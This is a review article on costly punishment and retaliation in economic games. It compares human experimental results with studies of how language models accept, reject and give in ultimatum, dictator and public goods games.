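# Costly punishment and retaliation by language models in economic games

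## The games, and what makes a punishment costly

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower another player's payoff. Experimental economists have studied it in people since the 1980s, mostly by having strangers play short games for small sums of money, under rules that would never lead a selfish player to punish anyone. In the early 2020s, researchers began to test language models on the same games. Interpreting the models' choices requires attention to each game's rules, because the same act of revenge can lower a player's own payoff in one game and raise it in another.

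### Splitting a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10, with a responder. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder rejects. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. People mostly behave differently. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers.

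The 16% rejection rate comes from offers that people actually made, which averaged 40% of the pie. It isn't comparable to the overall rejection rate of a model that faces a fixed menu of offers from 0% to 50%, because the menu contains far more low offers. The acceptance threshold, meaning the lowest offer that a responder accepts more often than not, is better for comparing studies, although differences in method still matter. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept offers when experimenters used the strategy method, in which the responder states in advance an answer to every possible offer.

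Rejection also costs the responder money, and the proposer's offer determines how much. Turning down $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so the proposer loses $4 for each dollar the responder gives up. Turning down $4 costs the proposer only $1.50 per dollar. Punishment is therefore cheapest when the offer is lowest, so a responder who rejects low offers and accepts middling ones may be reacting to the price as well as to the unfairness.

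The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the responder's veto. One player divides the money and the other must accept the split, so a selfish dictator keeps everything. Because neither player can punish the other, fear of rejection can't explain a generous split, as it might in the ultimatum game. Dictator choices are therefore a fairly direct measure of a player's own standards.

### Paying to punish

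Other designs let the punisher choose how much to spend. One player first wrongs another, for example by splitting a sum unfairly or breaking an agreement. The victim or an observer can then spend their own money to take money from the offender, often removing three units for each unit spent. Economists call this second-party punishment when the victim does it and third-party punishment when an observer does it.

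Suppose a dictator keeps 90 of 100 tokens and leaves 10 for the victim, while an observer with 50 tokens watches. If the observer spends 10 tokens on punishment, the dictator drops to 60, the observer has 40 left, and the victim still has 10. A selfish player would not punish as either victim or observer, because spending tokens brings nothing back in a game played once among strangers. A victim who punishes may simply be angry about their own loss, but that can't explain why an observer punishes, since the observer lost nothing to the dictator.

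### Public goods, with and without punishment

A public goods game puts the same problem to a group. Each of $n$ members receives $y$ tokens and decides, at the same time as the others, how many of them ($g_i$) to put into a common project. Every member then earns $a$ for each token in the project, whoever contributed it:

$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na.$$

A contributed token returns only $a$ to the player who gave it, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But it returns $na$ to the group, so the group does best when everyone contributes everything. With the usual values of four players, 20 tokens each and $a = 0.4$, each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if no one contributes.

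Peer punishment adds a second stage, in which members see what each of them contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In theory, selfish players should still contribute nothing in any round. A selfish player will not pay to punish in the last round, and everyone can foresee this, so the threat of punishment does not deter anyone. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

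Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction on 112 students in Zurich over ten-round games, and it failed. In groups whose members changed every round, mean contributions were 3.7 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, they were 7.5 and 17.0. By the last round, contributions without punishment had fallen to 1.9 tokens in the changing groups and 3.2 in the fixed ones, compared with 12.3 and 18.2 with punishment. The further a member's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more heavily the others punished that member.

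That result does not hold everywhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Each token spent on punishment removed three from the person punished. Students in every city punished free riders to fairly similar degrees, but cities differed in antisocial punishment, the punishing of people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in Boston and Melbourne did very little of this, while those in some other cities punished generous members about as harshly as free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions in the punishment game (a rank correlation of −0.90), and these averages ranged from 90% of the endowment down to 29%. In five of the cities, the option to punish brought no significant gain in cooperation.

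Revenge seems to be part of the explanation, since people who received more punishment in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. These differences complicate comparisons between models and "humans". A model that fined a generous contributor would seem very unusual compared with students in Boston, but much less so compared with students in Athens or Muscat.

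### When hitting back is profitable

Without a punishment stage, group members can retaliate against a free rider only by contributing less. At the values above, each token a member withholds leaves that member 0.6 better off and costs every other member 0.4, including those who kept contributing.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same feature in its simplest form. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives a reward $R$; if both defect, each receives $P$. If only one defects, the defector receives $T$ and the cooperator receives $S$. The game requires $T > R > P > S$, for instance 5, 3, 1 and 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more in that round, so a selfish player defects in a single game. By the backward argument already described, a selfish player also defects in every round of a series whose length both players know. If the length is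 uncertain, a selfish player may cooperate for as long as the other does, because defecting can gain less in the current round than it loses in later rounds once the other player stops cooperating.

Suppose one player defects and the other responds by defecting in the next round. With the numbers above, the retaliator earns 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects again, and 5 instead of 3 if the opponent goes back to cooperating. Defecting raises the retaliator's payoff in that round in both cases, though it may lower later payoffs if it sets off a long series of retaliations. A player who wants revenge and a player who has merely concluded that the opponent cannot be trusted will both make this move.

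A responder who rejects a positive offer in a one-shot ultimatum game is certain to lose money and has no later round in which to earn it back. A model that turns down $2 therefore gives up a stated payoff and leaves the proposer worse off, whether or not that was its aim. Defecting after a defection in the prisoner's dilemma is more ambiguous, because selfishness could also explain it. Some experiments avoid this ambiguity by adding a third move, in which a player pays to reduce the other's payoff.

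### Four motives for one act

The fact that a punishment was costly doesn't show why the player paid for it. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 may be acting from inequality aversion, which means she dislikes the gap between $8 and $2 whoever or whatever produced it. She would then reject the same split if a lottery had drawn it. She may instead want retribution, making the proposer suffer for treating her badly, which would give her no reason to reject a split drawn by lottery. Her motive may also be deterrence, or teaching the proposer to offer more next time, which makes sense only if there is a next time and the proposer learns of the punishment. Finally, she may be spiteful. Spite is a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, so she could also pay to hurt someone who had been generous.

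One person can have more than one of these motives, so experimenters separate them by changing the game and seeing which choices people still make. Playing once against a stranger removes most, though perhaps not all, of the reason to punish as a deterrent. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) noted that people might still hope their punishment would lead others in the session to punish too, so they ran a public goods game in which nobody learned whether they had been punished until all ten rounds were over. A player who paid to punish in that game could not expect to change anyone's behaviour during it.

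The most useful evidence on spite comes from having the same people play two games. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) had 754 adults from one city and 623 university freshmen split €20 as dictators and also accept or reject every possible ultimatum offer. Among those who refused anything short of an equal split, 70% in the city sample and 72% of the students had given away exactly half as dictators, so they held others to a rule they followed themselves. But 17% in the city sample and 15% of the students had given nothing. People who gave half and people who gave nothing were indistinguishable as responders, and both groups rejected unequal offers more often than people who gave something in between.

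Brañas-Garza and colleagues call giving nothing as dictator and rejecting positive offers an unequivocal sign of competitive spite. That seems a little too strong. The same two choices could come from a person who keeps everything when in charge but resents a low offer from someone else, or from a person who minds inequality only when on the losing side of it. Both hold others to a standard they don't keep themselves, but neither has a general wish to do harm. The method does show that a rejection alone does not reveal a concern for fairness, and that the rejecter's conduct as dictator is informative. Researchers can run the same check on language models at almost no expense.

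### Why measure this in AI systems

The main argument for running such tests is more about the motive for punishing than the act. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, is a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. It starts from the idea that parties end up in damaging fights because each gambles on what the other will concede. When a fight destroys resources on both sides, a spiteful party counts the other side's loss as partial compensation for its own, and if it wins, it enjoys the victory more because the loser has less. Spite therefore makes settling peacefully relatively less attractive, even for a system that otherwise wants ordinary things.

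Macé and colleagues think it is desirable for AI systems to punish some uncooperative behaviour, because a system that cannot deter others is open to exploitation. They worry about systems that value punishment in itself rather than for its effects, and they admit that good tests for telling the two apart do not yet exist. Their definition of spite includes vengefulness as well as the unconditional wish to harm. Limiting the term to the unconditional wish is more convenient for interpreting experiments, since a vengeful player leaves a fair partner alone and a spiteful one may not. One of the ways they think spite could arise is directly relevant to language models. A system that learns by imitating people who retaliate even when it does not benefit them may come to value retaliation in itself, as well as copying the behaviour.

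### How a language model plays

A researcher presents a game to a language model in a written prompt that states the rules, the payoffs, the model's role and what the other player has done, and ends with a request for a choice. The other player may be a fixed script, a second model, or a fictional player. The model retains nothing between runs, so in a repeated game the researcher's program includes the history of earlier rounds in each new prompt.

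Wording can change which game the model is playing. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) presented the games as everyday stories to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), later versions of it, and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model also from 2020. They could not find believable reasons for the proposer to lose money after a rejection, so in their ultimatum game a rejection costs the responder money but does not punish the proposer, at least not financially. Checking such stories is also hard. When Chan and colleagues had people and a language model judge whether a scenario had the intended structure, the rate of false approvals reached up to 85% for the prisoner's dilemma.

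The model's reply involves chance. At each step the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the draws follow the model's own probabilities. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the software almost always picks the most probable option. If a model gives "reject" a 51% probability and "accept" 49% in a one-word answer, it will reject about half the time at temperature 1 and practically always at temperature 0. Two papers that use different temperatures can therefore report very different rejection rates for the same model and offer, and both can be correct.

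Researchers usually repeat each prompt, often dozens or hundreds of times, and report the share of runs in which the model punished. A 16% rejection rate in human experiments measures something different, because it comes from many people who differ from one another. A hundred runs of one model are closer to one person with no memory answering the same question a hundred times. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but they don't show how the answer would change if the researcher renamed the players or reordered the options.

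Students in the Fehr and Gächter sessions earned $34 on average, and punishing a free rider reduced their earnings. A language model receives nothing in any of these games. Its payoff is a number in the prompt, and its punishment is costly only in that it chose an option with a lower number for its own role.

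## How often language models reject unfair offers

### The first acceptance curves

In an early study of language models as ultimatum responders, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked models what other people would do. They wanted to reproduce well-known experiments with simulated participants, so they wrote the game as a third-person scene in which Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The prompt ends with "Ms. Huang decides to", and the model supplies the next word.

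Aher and colleagues did not sample an answer. They took the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them so that the two added up to one:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{p_{\text{accept}}}{p_{\text{accept}} + p_{\text{reject}}}$$

This is the acceptance rate they would get by running the prompt endlessly at temperature 1. They calculated it for all eleven whole-dollar offers and for 10,000 pairs of names, which stood in for different people. They adjusted the prompt's wording until the two valid words had nearly all the probability, and only then looked at the acceptance rates, so that they couldn't choose the wording that gave the most human-looking result.

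One study tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2022. The two smallest, text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001, accepted almost everything, including offers of $0. A third rejected almost everything, including offers of the full $10. A fourth accepted $0 about 60% of the time and $10 every time, but its acceptance rate otherwise varied little with the amount. Only text-davinci-002, the most capable of the five, accepted offers at rates similar to people's. It rarely accepted $0 or $1, almost always accepted $5 or more, and stayed close to the averages from human studies in between.

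None of the three models distinguished a fair offer from an insulting one, so their answers contain no information about fairness. A single rejection rate is a poor measure because it would hide this. Averaging the answers would make the third model look like a very harsh punisher and the first two look perfectly selfish.

The acceptance threshold of text-davinci-002 varied with the players' genders. On average, a simulated man accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while a simulated woman accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. The threshold was therefore no higher than $2 in the first case and above $2 in the second, although only the titles "Mr." and "Ms." had been swapped. Individual names also had a consistent effect, since pairs that accepted $2 unusually often tended to accept $3 unusually often too.

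The close match with human data is less impressive because the model was predicting what Ms. Huang would do rather than deciding for itself. Aher and colleagues also created new versions of the study's other three experiments, in case the model had read about the originals, but did not do so for the ultimatum game.

### Asking the model for its own minimum

Some later researchers still wrote their prompts in the third person. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), for instance, told the model to impersonate a human called Jerry and complete a sentence about what Jerry decides. Most recent experiments instead address the model directly as the responder.

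One way to measure rejection rates is to state an offer and ask the model to accept or reject it. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) tells the model that a proposer received 100 tokens with real monetary value, states the offer, and gives the options "Accept" and "Reject". *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version with sums from 2 to 10 and 100 repetitions of each configuration at temperature 1. Researchers can then work out the acceptance threshold from the decisions.

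Researchers can also ask the model for the lowest offer it would accept. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the responder for the smallest part of $100 it would accept, to be answered with only a whole number. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses nearly the same question. This method needs far fewer queries because one answer covers every possible offer, but it assumes that the model would act on its stated minimum. A model like text-ada-001 could give a minimum of $30 and then accept an actual offer of $0, and the researcher would not detect the inconsistency.

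*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the second method on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B (2024). It compared 100 valid answers from each model with a large set of human answers from earlier research. GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen set significantly lower minimums than people did, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-4o set a minimum of $1 out of $100 in all 100 answers.

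As dictator, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 every time. In the human experiments on dictators and responders described earlier, people who gave half were among those most likely to reject unequal offers. GPT-4o also gave half, but with the threshold it named, it would almost never reject an unequal offer. Brañas-Garza and colleagues took the opposite pattern, giving nothing and rejecting low offers, as a sign of spite.

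However, a $1 minimum is within the human range. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from the human data, then checked which was more common among people. GPT-4o passed this test in every game. A model that always answers $1 can pass only if many people also answer $1, so GPT-4o's answers resemble those of one group of people but not those of people who demand much more.

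When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with 21 options in steps of $5, answers changed significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and task across their games. As responder, GPT-4o had always given the same answer to the open question, an amount between $0 and $5 that the new format didn't offer. Giving the models a persona, such as an occupation, changed their answers more often in the responder task than in any other.

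### Thresholds across models

Araujo and Uhlig (2026) made the widest comparison in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asking six models for the lowest share they would accept. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and whether each player was a human or an AI, and ran each of the 16 combinations at least 50 times. The table shows their averages beside the earlier results. The last column gives the values that their regression on the size of the sum predicts at $10 and $10,000.

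| Model and year | Study | Lowest acceptable share of the sum | From $10 to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | Aher and colleagues | between 20% and 50%, depending on names | not tested |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Wang and colleagues | 1% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Wang and colleagues | lower than humans | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | Wang and colleagues | lower than humans | not tested |
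| DeepSeek-V3 (2025) | Wang and colleagues | not significantly lower than humans | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | Araujo and Uhlig | 0.2% | no change |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Araujo and Uhlig | 10% | 6% to 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Araujo and Uhlig | 12% | 20% to 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | Araujo and Uhlig | 16% | 24% to 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | Araujo and Uhlig | 36% | 43% to 29% |
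| Mistral 7B (2023) | Araujo and Uhlig | 47% | no significant change |

Araujo and Uhlig treat 25% as a reasonable threshold for a human responder. By that standard, four of their six models would reject fewer offers than people do, and two would reject more. Those two are the smallest models in their set, but size does not reliably predict rejection, since the equally small Llama and Qwen models in the 2025 comparison accepted smaller offers than people do.

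One study sorts the models' behaviour into three modes. In "Spock mode" a model maximises its payoff, offering little and accepting nearly anything. In "human mode" it offers a fairly even split and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode" it gives away well over half. When responding to offers, the models mostly tended towards Spock mode. Altruistic mode appeared mainly when models made the offers. Llama 3.2 3B offered 68% on average and Mistral 7B offered 62%, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5 mini.

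The two models that offered the most as proposers also demanded the most as responders. This comparison is only a rough substitute for a dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, because the risk of rejection often appears in the models' written explanations for generous offers.

When DeepSeek-R1-Distill advised a human on splitting money with an AI, it suggested offering the AI around 10%. When it played the AI in the same situation, the minimum share it would accept was higher on average. Araujo and Uhlig calculate that an AI using that average threshold would have rejected every one of these offers, and the human would have earned nothing.

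The averages can also mislead. Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left Llama 3.2 3B with 597, fewer than the 800 that 50 runs of each combination would give. Its average of 36% combines situations in which it demanded at least half with one in which it demanded far less, so 36% is not typical of either.

GPT-5 mini is the newest model in the table. Searches in October 2026 found no acceptance rates or thresholds for frontier models released in 2026. The evidence on large commercial models from Western companies therefore covers only GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, which both accept almost any offer. Araujo and Uhlig ran their other five models on an ordinary laptop, so the stricter thresholds in their data come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

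### Higher stakes

The size of the sum should make no difference to a responder who cares only about money, and GPT-5 mini fits this description. For the other models, Araujo and Uhlig estimated how the minimum share $m$ changes with the sum $A$ in dollars:

$$m = c + b\,(\log_{10} A - 1)$$

Here $c$ is the minimum share a model accepts when the sum is $10, and $b$ is the change in that minimum each time the sum becomes ten times larger. For Gemma 3, $c$ is 20.4% and $b$ is −5.8 percentage points, so the fitted minimum falls to about 3% at $10,000. DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Llama 3.2 3B also accept smaller shares as the sum grows.

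Gemma's fitted minimum acceptable offer is about $2 when there is $10 to divide and about $310 when there is $10,000. It would thus accept $3 in the small game but reject $300 in the large one. With higher stakes, Gemma tolerates more unequal splits, but the most money it would give up by rejecting an offer, based on its answers, is also higher.

Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, became stricter as the sum grew, but only in one of the four pairings. When both players were AIs, the minimum share it would accept rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. In the other three pairings, the minimum stayed below 8% and fell as the sum grew. Averaging the four pairings would therefore make the model wrongly appear to become stricter in general.

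### Human and AI opponents

The smaller Llama model, from the same company and year, showed nearly the opposite pattern with other AIs. It generally demanded at least half when either player was human. When both players were AIs, it demanded about 23% of $10 and almost nothing of the largest sums, so its demands fell as the stakes rose, while the other model's increased.

The other models show no common pattern either. Averaged over the other experimental conditions, Llama 3.2 3B's threshold was 13 percentage points higher with a human proposer than with an AI proposer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill's was 6 points higher. Llama 3.3 70B's threshold was 15 points lower with a human proposer, and Gemma's was 3 points lower. GPT-5 mini's was less than half a point higher, and Mistral's hardly changed.

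The results for the responder's identity are harder to interpret because Araujo and Uhlig's prompts change two things at once, either of which could explain the differences. With an AI responder, the model plays for itself and is asked what share "you would accept", but with a human responder, it advises a user who asks what share "I should accept". This changes both who gets the money and whether the question is about what the model would do or what is advisable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill set its threshold 11 points lower when advising a human, and Llama 3.2 3B set it 30 points higher.

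The language of the prompt may affect acceptance rates as much as the opponent does. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), where models negotiated in conversation, the average acceptance rate across all pairings was 92% in English, 84% in Hindi, 75% in Gujarati and 69% in Punjabi. First offers averaged 43 in English and 41 in Punjabi, so lower offers explain little of the gap.

Some of these refusals, though, were probably steps in the haggling that were followed by an agreement, rather than costly punishment. The two players' average payoffs in English add up to about 98. If they had 100 to divide, as the figures suggest, and 8% of games had ended with nothing, that total could have been at most 92.

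### Rejecting an offer for someone else

People who let a language model negotiate for them may want it to reject bad offers, and the other party may resent being refused by a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) examined whether people consider such refusals appropriate. In October 2025, they showed the ultimatum game to a representative sample of Americans, 1,505 of whom passed an attention check. Participants rated how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer, from 0 to 10 out of a total of 10. Some read about two human players, others about a human making an offer to a language model that decided on a person's behalf, and others about a model making an offer to a human.

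Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer in their group, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would find appropriate, even if they disagreed. Niszczota and Antoniou converted the four ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

People's ratings did not differ significantly between a model and a human responder, either across all offers (p = 0.17) or for any single offer after correction for the eleven comparisons. The researchers had expected people to object more to rejections by a model, but people apparently accept that a model may enforce fairness on someone else's behalf.

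People may object slightly more when a model rejects an unfair offer than when a human does. For offers of 0, 1 and 2, which responders are most likely to reject, participants rated a model's rejection about 0.1 lower than a human's. The study had enough participants to detect a modest effect reliably, but it could have missed one this small. Even so, public disapproval seems a minor obstacle compared with the models' own thresholds for rejecting offers. If someone delegated the decision to GPT-4o or GPT-5 mini without further instructions, the model would probably accept nearly every offer that people consider unfair.

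People judged it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a human, but only if the offer was generous. The difference was between 0.12 and 0.17 for offers of 6 to 10, and was not significant for offers below half. This restriction is not in the abstract. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people consider it unfair for a model to give away too much of the money belonging to the person it represents.

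These are ratings of what is proper, and people may behave differently when their own money is at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when they came from an AI rather than a human. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had found that people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than from computers. Niszczota and Antoniou note that their own study covered a single round, while the 2025 experiment used repeated play, so the difference in games may partly explain the disagreement.

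## Why models reject offers

A model that rejects $2 out of $10 may be averse to unequal payoffs, responding to another player's unfair act, or repeating the best-known result of an experiment described many times in its training text. These explanations predict different behaviour when the experimenter changes the game. If nobody chose the split, a model averse to inequality should still reject it, but one responding to unfair treatment should not. A model repeating the published result should keep rejecting the offers people usually reject, even when new payoffs make that a mistake.

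### The formula for inequality aversion

Most estimates of inequality aversion use a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For player $i$ with payoff $x_i$ and another player $j$ with payoff $x_j$, it is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\,\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\,\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much the player minds each dollar by which the other is ahead, and $\beta$ measures how much the player minds each dollar of their own lead. Economists often call $\alpha$ envy and $\beta$ guilt. Both are zero for a selfish player.

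Suppose a proposer offers a share $s$ of the pie, less than half. The responder would get $s$ and the proposer $1-s$, so the proposer would be ahead by $1-2s$. Accepting is worth $s - \alpha(1-2s)$ to the responder. Rejecting is worth zero, since both players get nothing and are equal. The responder therefore accepts when

$$s - \alpha(1-2s) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

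With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.5/2$, or 25% of the pie. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $1/3$, or 33%. The threshold approaches 50% as $\alpha$ grows without reaching it, so even an extremely envious responder accepts an equal split. Guilt doesn't affect the threshold because the responder gets less than the proposer in all of these offers.

Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives $\alpha = s/(1-2s)$, which converts any measured threshold $s$ into an estimate of envy. GPT-4o's 1% minimum implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.01. The 25% that Araujo and Uhlig treat as reasonable for a person implies an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The 47% they measured for Mistral 7B implies nearly 8.

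The formula also predicts that the percentage threshold doesn't depend on the size of the pie, since multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 multiplies every term by 1,000. But Gemma 3's fitted threshold falls from 20% at $10, which implies an $\alpha$ of 0.33, to 3% at $10,000, which implies 0.03.

### Estimates from dictator giving

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, estimated both parameters from dictator games. It tested ten open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, whose weights anyone can download. Most gave away close to half the pot in at least some versions of the prompt. Gemma 3 gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little.

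A dictator who gives a share $p$ below one half has utility $(1-p) - \beta(1-2p)$. Giving one more dollar costs a dollar and shrinks the lead by two, so the dictator gives half if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Giving is thus informative about guilt, while rejecting is informative about envy. (Cook and colleagues use the letters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the other way round.)

Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms. When converted back, the guilt estimates are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The envy estimates range from 1.1 for OLMo 2 to 3.3 for Maverick. The human values they cite are about 0.42 and 0.49. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied. They conclude that all the fitted models except Maverick are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

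If the envy estimates were right, these models would reject any offer below a threshold of 34% to 43%. But Cook and colleagues had no model play the responder, and there is good reason to doubt the estimates. In a dictator game, envy matters only for gifts of more than half, which a selfish dictator would avoid anyway, so the data contain very little information about envy. The highest estimate is also for Maverick, one of the least generous models.

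The guilt estimates also imply, strangely, that eight of the nine fitted models would destroy their own money just to be less far ahead. Each has a $\beta$ above 1, which means that losing a dollar relieves more than a dollar's worth of guilt.

Giving also depended heavily on the role in the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1% when it advised the dictator, gave about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and gave about 44% when the prompt described "Player A" and then assigned it that role. Llama 4 Scout recommended about 1% as an adviser and gave about 45% as a player. Cook and colleagues consider the models' preferences consistent because the size of the pot made no difference, but they seem consistent only in a narrow sense, since the preference for giving nearly disappeared when these two models gave advice.

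The other set of estimates does include decisions by a responder. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates $\alpha$ at 0.454 and $\beta$ at 0.542 for Google's Gemma 7B (2024), compared with typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 to 0.3 for $\beta$. These estimates imply less envy and more guilt than in people. But a responder with an $\alpha$ of 0.454 should reject offers below 24% of the total, and Gemma 7B accepted any positive offer, including 1 out of 10.

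The small pies, of 2 to 10 units, may explain the mismatch. In a pie of 3, the smallest positive offer is a third of it, so accepting that offer shows only that $\alpha$ is at most 1. In a pie of 10, accepting an offer of 1 shows that $\alpha$ is at most 0.125. The estimate of $\beta$ has a separate problem because it comes from ultimatum games, where a proposer may be generous to avoid rejection.

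Even a careful estimate of a model's preferences from one task may not predict its behaviour in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open-weight models from 2026 (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) ten established tests of preferences, including inequality aversion, and five new ones. The models also played three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a behavioural model fitted to one game predicted play in the others with some success.

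### The same split without a proposer

*GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rejections depend on someone having proposed the split. The study used text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of GPT-3.5, which advised a user rather than playing for itself. In one condition, the user asked whether to accept another player's offer. In the other, the user chose between the same split and nothing for both players, but no one had proposed the split.

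When nobody had proposed a split, the model almost never advised the user to choose nothing for both people, even if the alternative was €1 for the user and €9 for the other person. It sometimes advised rejecting the same split when it was an offer, but the rate seldom exceeded 10%. At face value, this is evidence that the model responds weakly to unfair treatment and has no aversion to getting less than the other person.

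Schmidt and colleagues compare the model's 10% rejection rate with two human rates, 16% and 40%, and cite the same source for both. In the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, 16% is the average rejection rate and 40% is the average offer, so the 40% rejection rate may be a mix-up of the two. Even a comparison with 16% understates the gap between the model and people, because the model faced mostly low offers, which people reject more often.

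The rejections depended strongly on temperature. For the worst offer, the presence of a proposer raised the rejection rate by 0.2 percentage points at temperature 0.5, by 4.0 at temperature 1 and by 10.6 at temperature 1.5. Schmidt and colleagues describe the "warmer" model as more retaliatory and more like an emotional person, but they also suggest a mechanical explanation, which arithmetic supports. When a model chooses between two words, the odds at temperature $\tau$ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/\tau$. A model that rejects 4% of the time at temperature 1 should therefore reject 0.2% at 0.5 and 10.7% at 1.5. The observed rises are almost identical to these figures, so the model's underlying tendency to reject need not have changed.

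It is also unclear whether the model was recommending punishment. Schmidt and colleagues asked it each comprehension question ten times. When asked from the proposer's side what the proposer has after a rejection, it always answered €10, but the correct answer is nothing. When asked from the responder's side what the responder has after rejecting, it was always wrong. If the model assumed that the proposer would keep the full €10, then on that assumption its advice to reject would hurt only the user. The plain choice stated that both players would get nothing, so the two conditions may have differed in clarity as well as in whether someone had acted unfairly. The effects also reversed direction in alternative regressions (logit and probit), and Schmidt and colleagues advise caution.

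One result suggests an aversion to being ahead. When the user had a plain choice between getting €10 while the other person got nothing and both getting nothing, the model advised the second option in more than 35% of cases. A guilt parameter above 1 predicts this money-burning. But when another player had offered the user the whole €10, the model rarely advised refusing it.

In the dictator game, the model also advised users to give about 45 cents more for each extra euro the other person had previously given them. But it suggested giving more to someone who had given nothing than to someone who had made a small gift, so the pattern is hard to describe as gratitude.

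### Generosity with and without the threat of rejection

A player who expects people to punish unfair offers should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, and people tend to offer more. Text-davinci-003 instead advised giving 64% of the money in the dictator game and offering 41% in the ultimatum game.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made the same comparison for ten models, asking each 150 times per condition. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment in villages in Northeast India, which were worded to encourage low offers. The stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees.

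Five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators: GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), except at the highest stake, and GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (all 2025). The other five gave more as dictators: GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024), and Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). DeepSeek-R1 had the clearest strategy. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. In its written reasoning, it considered how little it could offer without provoking a rejection.

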